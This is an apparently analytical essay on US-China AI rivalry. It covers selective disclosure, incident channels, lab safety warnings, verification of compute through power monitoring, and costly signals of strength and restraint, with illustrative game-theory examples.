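### How decisive the AI race is

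Nobody can observe m directly, but several facts would help to estimate it, including how long leads last. China's best released models are still only about six months behind America's, so the American lead has not yet let the United States pull away. This suggests that small leads have not been very decisive so far, and that openness about each side's position probably reduces the risk of an accident for now.

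An intelligence recursion could change that. If the gap between the countries widened as their laboratories automated more of their work, that would be a warning sign. The evidence would be stronger if the follower had similar computing power, since American chip controls could also widen the gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain scientists and officials are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then greatly increased spending, and physicists kept their results secret. In AI, the equivalent would be developers reliably predicting which further investment would produce a decisive capability. Confident public statements are weaker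 evidence, because companies also make them to attract investors.

How much time a developer saves by cutting corners also matters. In the same volume as Kreps, Miles Brundage notes that AI companies' reports usually describe outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. A developer six months behind could not catch up by skipping three weeks of tests, but it might by skipping six months of precautions. Governments could estimate the time saved if laboratories disclosed how much time and computing power they use for safety.

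## Selective disclosure and confidence-building measures

A government that agrees to share information about its AI can still mislead its partners by revealing only the true facts that will lead them to a wrong conclusion. This is selective disclosure, and economists have studied when it works.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers about sellers who know more than their customers, argued that hiding bad news should fail if sellers can prove the truth. Their argument also applies to states. Suppose a state's AI capability is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the state wants to look strong and can prove its level at no cost. If its rival assumed that a silent state was average, at 60, states at 80 and 100 would prove their level to be rated higher. The states still silent would then average 40, so the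 state at 60 would prove its level too, and then the state at 40 would do the same. The rival can therefore infer that a silent state is at 20.

The argument assumes the rival knows that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without this assumption, those with unfavorable evidence can withhold it. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has never measured its capability, and that an unmeasured state's expected level is 60. States that know they are at 20 or 40 can stay silent and pass as unmeasured, and the rival estimates a silent state's level at about 51. This fits AI well because a foreign government seldom knows which tests a laboratory has run on an unreleased model.

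Disclosure can also harm the discloser, as Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. If the proof reveals how a state's models work, proving its level might harm the state as much as losing 25 points. States at 80 and 100 would still disclose. A state at 60 would stay silent, because disclosure would leave it with only 35, while silence would see it rated 40 alongside the weaker states.

Sellers all want their products to look good, but a state may prefer to look weak. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to want to look strong or weak. States with capability levels of 20 and 40 that want to look strong will stay silent, and so will states at 80 and 100 that want to look weak. The silent states average 60, which is what the rival would have guessed anyway.

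A state with several pieces of evidence can disclose only some of them. If its model scores 80, 75, 70, 50, 45 and 40 per cent on six tests, the average is 60. The state can publish the best three results, which average 75, or the worst three, which average 45. A rival would have reason to ask for the other results only if it knew about the other tests.

### Measures proposed for AI

Most proposals for sharing information about AI are confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce mistrust without limiting what anyone builds. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information routinely, and notify each other of incidents and review them. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at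 sea. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line for urgent cases, such as an autonomous system that malfunctions, or one that is hijacked and attacks infrastructure in several countries. The existing hotlines were not designed to connect people who understand AI. Under other proposals, governments would share test results, evaluate models jointly or visit each other's data centres. A state could comply with any of these measures and still give a false impression of its capabilities.

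| Measure | What a partner would learn | How a state could mislead its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of large training runs or new models | Size and date | Divide a project into parts too small to declare, or time a release to suit a negotiation |
| Incident hotline | That something has gone wrong | Report only incidents that reveal little, or call a deliberate act an accident |
| Shared test results | Scores on some tests | Choose tests on which the model does unusually well or badly |
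| Joint evaluation | What one model can do | Supply an older model |
| Visits | What is at the sites on the list | Leave a site off the list |

Selective disclosure has precedents in Israel's managed visits to its Dimona nuclear site and in companies' choice of benchmarks. Notification thresholds have also caused disputes over military exercises. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, obliges states to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, while some Western officials expected up to 100,000. The count depended largely on whether simultaneous manoeuvres were treated as one exercise. A rule on declaring large AI training runs would likewise raise the question of whether runs that contribute to a single model count as one.

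The host has much less room to arrange a false impression if visitors pick the site or the test at short notice. But visitors can only pick from the sites and models they know about, so this does little to expose an undeclared model.

Joint evaluation is difficult even between companies in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in a 2025 pilot. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. Even if they had, the tests would have left out the unreleased models that a rival government would most like to know about.

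### Why advanced developers may withhold warnings

A developer that publicly warns of a dangerous capability also suggests that it has a model with that capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, perhaps by patching software, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

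In Ding's worked example, 70 per cent of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced. A warning is worth 4 to any laboratory with the evidence, but preparing it takes away an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses 1. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced.

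If every laboratory had to publish its evidence, the rival would put the chance that the evidence came from an advanced laboratory at 70 per cent and would always speed up. But when warnings are voluntary, a rival that always sped up would deter many advanced laboratories from warning. Advanced laboratories would warn only if preparing the warning cost less than 1, so they would warn 8 per cent of the time, while other laboratories would warn 25 per cent of the time. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

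The outcome lies in between. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 18 per cent of their dangerous findings and other laboratories report 28 per cent, so there is exactly a 60 per cent chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory.

In the model, rewarding laboratories for warnings can increase the risk of an accident. If a reward raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7, advanced laboratories report 33 per cent of their findings and the others report 50 per cent, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. The risk is then higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Without an outside reward, warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that shares in the harm from an accident will warn only if the protection outweighs the danger of a faster race.

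A confidential channel to defenders works much better. When Ding adds one that the rival cannot see but that reaches somewhat fewer defenders, some advanced laboratories use it instead of warning publicly. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. The companies handled the 2026 cryptography findings in a partly similar way, telling the US government months before the public learned of the danger.

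The numbers are illustrative, and there is little evidence yet of how strongly rivals react to warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme to give defenders access to its models, but Ding accepts that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence that laboratories react to news of progress in general is better. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

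### When rivals doubt the warning

Ding assumes that everyone believes the evidence of danger, but OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". A 2026 conference paper, *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, examines this kind of suspicion by modelling two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

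In the model, both laboratories can get stuck demanding very strong evidence before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence to make the danger look more serious can make matters worse by undermining trust in anything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

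A laboratory that is far ahead may be the first to see a danger but also the one its rivals are least likely to believe. A lead of a few months would be less of an obstacle because rivals could expect to check the claim fairly soon, although the harm could occur before they did.

Both papers are about laboratories, so their results apply only partly to states, but states face the same basic conflict. A government that warns a rival about a dangerous model also reveals something about its own progress, and the more advanced it is, the more it has to lose. It may fear sabotage as well as faster competition, which would make it even more reluctant to speak. Its warning would also raise the same suspicion. If Washington warned Beijing that a certain kind of model was too dangerous to build, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the United States was trying to preserve its lead.

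Other parts of the models fit states less well. Ding's result depends on the rival having a realistic chance of catching up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have more reason to disclose. China's lag of about six months suggests that the race is still open, so the pessimistic version seems more relevant for now. Governments can also order their companies to report dangerous findings, which would avoid the problem at home but not abroad. Ding assumes that warnings can be verified, whereas Washington and Beijing have no outside body that both trust to verify them.

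The largest difference is that the confidential channel in Ding's model helps because the rival cannot see it, whereas a line between Washington and Beijing delivers the warning to the rival. The model therefore implies that the more advanced country has a reason to use such a line sparingly when a warning would reveal a new capability. That country has less reason to stay silent about an accident whose effects have already crossed the border, since the other side will probably notice anyway.

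### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Confidence-building measures are popular partly because actual limits on AI look difficult. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look alike, so a state can disguise a military project as a commercial one. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

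States accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear power reactors because a reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces. Inspecting an AI model could reveal much more, since the inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the army uses it.

Coe and Vaynman described the trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement must let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it could use the information in an attack. Suppose inspectors had to see 60 per cent of a country's AI facilities to be confident of catching a violation, but could plan effective sabotage after seeing 40 per cent. No amount of access would then satisfy both sides, even if neither intended to cheat. If better methods cut the access inspectors needed to 30 per cent, an agreement would become possible. The trade-off also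 makes a refusal to admit inspectors ambiguous, since an honest state and a cheating one could both cite security.

Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion seems too strong for some kinds of limit, because inspectors could count chips, or check that a data centre was switched off, without reading any code. Their conclusion is much more convincing for limits on what a model may do, because the same model might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army.

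Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military and civilian uses of AI easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still stood above ground and used liquid fuel. They suggest that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could create a similar difference by requiring military AI to use distinct hardware, safety protocols or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

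The missile case is less encouraging than it looks. A country that kept its missiles above ground to pass them off as space rockets would have left them exposed to attack, whereas leaving a watermark off software has almost no drawback. A labelling scheme would help honest states reassure each other, but a state that wanted to hide a military system could leave it unlabelled. Distinct hardware would be a better marker if the military system could not run well on ordinary chips.

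### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Beijing may have wanted to keep its experts away from American questions, but its choice of delegates could also reflect bureaucratic habit, since the foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

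Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the term does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

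Neither text obliges either side to reveal anything specific. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could exchange their practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Exchanging practices could be useful, since a good test for dangerous behaviour helps whoever uses it. But a government can describe how it tests models without disclosing what the tests found, or whether its laboratories run them on their best systems.

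Bessent also said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the two sides have not privately agreed on what counts as serious, each can decide for itself after an incident, when it has the most reason to choose a convenient definition. This is a good reason to settle the definitions early, as Godek and Elmgren propose.

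A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. A state that answers could still lie about whether a cyberattack was an accident. A channel is still useful when a system really has malfunctioned and neither side wants a conflict, because a quick explanation then serves both. The other government could compare the explanation with what it saw on its own networks.

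Some Americans value US-China AI talks partly as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may be right, but Chinese officials can read the same argument and so have a reason to say less. A cautious government would also keep the most informative participants at home, such as engineers who work on unreleased models.

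Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

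The understanding does not require either side to disclose anything, and it would be very hard to check. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its target. Even inspectors with full access might disagree about whether an officer who approves hundreds of computer recommendations an hour is involved in the decisions. The Lima understanding is also unverified, but its meaning is clearer because it covers a single, much rarer decision.

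### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

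The promise of outside testing goes further than anything Washington and Beijing have announced, because testers can contradict a company's account of its model. But the promise applies only "where appropriate," so a company could submit a released model for testing and withhold a stronger one. Foreign governments could learn more about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the Call, even though the US government did not join. They would get no comparable information about American or Chinese military systems, or about any model whose developer has not signed.

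## Signals that make claims about capability credible

Like Japan in 1904, a government that tells the truth about its AI may struggle to convince others, because a lying government would make the same claim. To be believed, it has to do something that a liar could not do or would not find worth doing.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies costly signals by whether the state incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four types to AI.

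| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later actions | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk | Now | None | A large testing centre |
| Instalment | Later | None | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Research that makes models easier to interpret |

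One action can combine several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that threatens war, because the shelters will save lives if it fights.

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory, learned how costly its signal was on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Raising the cost from 0 to 2 made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible, where the average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.0. Sunk costs and tied hands had a clear effect only at a cost of 10, and instalments had little effect even at that level. The comparison between kinds is shaky, though, because the wording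 probably influenced the answers. A signal that costs nothing should be equally credible under any label, yet the average ratings for costless signals ranged from 3.1 to 4.5.

Most of these signals show what a state is willing to do. An expensive testing centre, for example, is poor evidence of how good a country's models are. Evidence of strength may also matter more to rivals than evidence of willingness. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, found that mobilising troops made threats more effective in international crises, probably because it shifted the local military balance rather than because leaders would have been embarrassed to back down.

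### Three messages that need different evidence

A government might want a rival to believe "we are strong", "we are no stronger than we say" or "we will not use our strength against you".

A state can prove its strength by displaying it, because a weaker state cannot fake the display. A country whose best model solves 60 per cent of a set of hard tasks cannot publish one that solves 80 per cent. But a country whose best model solves 80 per cent can easily publish one that solves 60 per cent, so no display can prove that a state has nothing better. Similarly, in Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, the absence of a costly signal does not prove weakness.

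A state that wants to prove it is no stronger than it looks has to let others search for what it might be hiding. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a secret project. If inspectors would find such a project 80 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If they would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. Only a search that was certain to find the project would reduce the chance to zero.

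The promise not to use strength is about future choices, so neither a display nor a search can settle it.

### Showing strength

Releasing a model's weights is the most convincing proof of capability, because rivals can test the model themselves for as long as they like. It also gives away the most, since rivals can use, modify and learn from the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Selling access gives away less but is less convincing.

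A developer can show what its model can do without releasing it by solving a public problem. When Anthropic published attacks that Claude had found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, other cryptographers could check them without using Claude. A correct answer does not show how much human help or computing time it took, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. A rival could remove some of this doubt by choosing the problem and setting a short deadline. The developer still has to reveal the answer, which may be dangerous in cryptography.

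Outside evaluators can test a model that the developer doesn't want to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an ordinary software interface, with a little non-public information. At the next, they spend months with deeper access, internal documents and staff interviews. At the highest, they run continuous checks designed to catch active deception and have a full understanding of the company's models, hardware and management. The paper calls the result "treaty-grade" confirmation of the company's risks.

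The lowest level of access may be enough to show that a model is strong. Only access at or near the highest level could support a claim that a company has no better model, and even that would not cover other companies or a government laboratory. Deeper access also gives auditors more information that a rival would like to steal. The rival has to trust the auditors too, and Beijing might not accept the word of an American organisation about an American company.

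If the rival ran the tests itself, it would have secrets to protect too, because the tests might reveal what it fears or already knows. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a secure area of a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side can see the other's sensitive data. The evaluators could also check that the tested model has the same weights as the one in use. But the chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government, and the tests are still immature.

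### Strength through a handicap

A strong state can also prove its strength by giving some of it up. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich 2022) borrows this idea from theoretical biology. In its model, a state can weaken itself while making a demand. Doing so signals strength if the handicap would harm a weak state's chances much more than a strong state's.

Suppose two states dispute $100 and war would cost each of them $20 (the numbers are illustrative, not Reich's). The state making the demand would win 95 per cent of the time if it is strong and 50 per cent if it is weak. A rival that was sure the state was strong would concede the whole $100, because fighting would on average leave it worse off than getting nothing. If the demand alone were enough to convince the rival that the state was strong, a weak state could therefore demand the whole $100 too.

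Now suppose the state can adopt a handicap that cuts a strong state's chance of winning to 80 per cent and a weak state's to 20 per cent. Against a handicapped strong state, the rival gets nothing on average whether it fights or concedes, so it is willing to fight some of the time. If it fights 30 per cent of the time, demanding $100 with the handicap is worth $88 on average to a strong state but only $70 to a weak one. A weak state can get $70 safely by making a modest demand without the handicap, so it gains nothing by copying the strong state. The handicap reveals strength only because the rival might fight.

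Reich's historical example is President Lincoln delaying the Emancipation Proclamation in July 1862. The Union had just lost a series of battles, and Secretary of State Seward feared that Britain and France would see the proclamation as an act of desperation and intervene. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam, which also delayed any unrest the proclamation might have caused in the Confederacy. The example only partly supports the theory. It shows that leaders considered how strong a decision would make them look, but British newspapers mocked the proclamation as a last resort even after Antietam.

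In AI, a government could let a rival choose the tasks for a public contest, then enter a model running on a tenth of the usual computing power. This would show its normal capability was higher, although a contest lacks the risk that deters weak states in Reich's model. Publishing a frontier model is closer to a true handicap, because a developer loses less by giving the model away if it expects to have a better one soon. But a company that is behind may also publish its best model to attract users, so publication is ambiguous evidence of hidden strength.

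### Showing that there is nothing more

Verified reporting of compute is the most promising way to support a claim of limited strength, because training a frontier model takes so many chips. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) writes that inspectors must check whether a declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if the listed chips are doing what their owner says, and complete if there are no other chips that could train a model.

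Power readings from a data centre are weak evidence on their own that a calculation was done correctly, although metering seems inexpensive and doesn't require seeing any code. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose a machine could do 200 operations in a day and its owner declares 100. Each declared operation might legitimately take anywhere from 1 to 1.6 units of energy, so the inspector has to accept a total of up to 160 units. The owner can do the declared work with 100 units and use the other 60 for secret work. If the secret work uses a simpler number format that needs half a unit per operation, the owner can hide 120 operations, or 60 per cent of the machine's 200-operation capacity. They fit into the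 unused half of the day because the simpler format also runs up to twice as fast.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but a schedule they designed to fool the meter still hid work equal to at least 41 per cent. An inspector could cut the limit to about 6 per cent with the fullest set of additional restrictions and access, including the power to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. The operator would have to give up some secrecy, because rerunning a job requires some access to its code and data.

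*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This could keep most information private until a dispute arose, but it would not help find undeclared sites.

A suspicious rival most needs to know whether a state has disclosed all its AI computing sites, which is harder to check than the sites it has disclosed. Total power use may not reveal a hidden site, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 1,000 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, similar to a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Parshall is more optimistic about detection because AI training uses power at an unusually steady rate. Even 16 chips with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as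 20 American homes. In one set of measurements, only six of 796 buildings used at least that much power at a nearly constant rate.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at roughly 4,000 sites. The local utility then compared readings from different points on its network and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

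An evader could hide chips behind the electricity meter of a larger user, such as a factory, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall calculates that a very large training run lasting two years would need about 20,000 H100s. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that many in one place. Smaller clusters could be hidden at far more sites, but in many scenarios the number of inspections needed is similar to the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year.

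These results apply best to a government looking for a private evader on its own territory. A government hiding its own project could falsify the grid data or generate power off the grid, which Parshall leaves out. A rival would therefore need its own trusted meters and the right to inspect factories. The data it gathered could also help it plan sabotage. Even a complete count of chips would not reveal a better training method or a model the state finished before the count began.

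### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. The main difficulty is that the future advantage could be worth more than anything the United States gave up now to show restraint.

Suppose a preventive attack would inflict a loss of 20 on the leading state, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the attack would also preserve its chance to dominate. Sunk costs and instalment costs therefore cannot distinguish the two.

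A public promise would bind the aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 100. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less to fear from other countries' anger. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. He adds that reassuring a rival often means accepting some vulnerability, so even a peaceful state may hesitate to do it.

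Reducible costs look more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But a dominant state might gain far more than the chips are worth, and it might try to take them back by force. Few governments would accept such an arrangement today.

Intentions can also change after an honest promise, because a new president may want different things or power may change what the old one wants. Let p be the chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive, c the rival's loss from attacking now, and V the rival's loss if the state later dominates it. The rival holds back only if p is no more than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, a 25 per cent chance that the state becomes aggressive is enough to provoke an attack.

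The United States could try to build models that refuse to help dominate other countries. To trust this promise of restraint, rivals would have to verify that the models refused reliably and that the United States was not hiding another powerful model.

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the United States may not need to reassure rivals completely. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose a rival puts the chances of these three things at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, each assuming the one before, and would attack if the combined chance reached 20 per cent. The combined chance is 24 per cent, so it attacks. If diplomacy and legal limits on the use of force cut the last figure to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits.

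This reply is persuasive as long as rivals remain uncertain, but proof of American strength could undo the reassurance. If a successful demonstration led a rival to put the chance of the United States gaining the advantage at 90 per cent instead of 60, the overall danger would rise to 27 per cent, even though the rival trusted American intentions as much as before.
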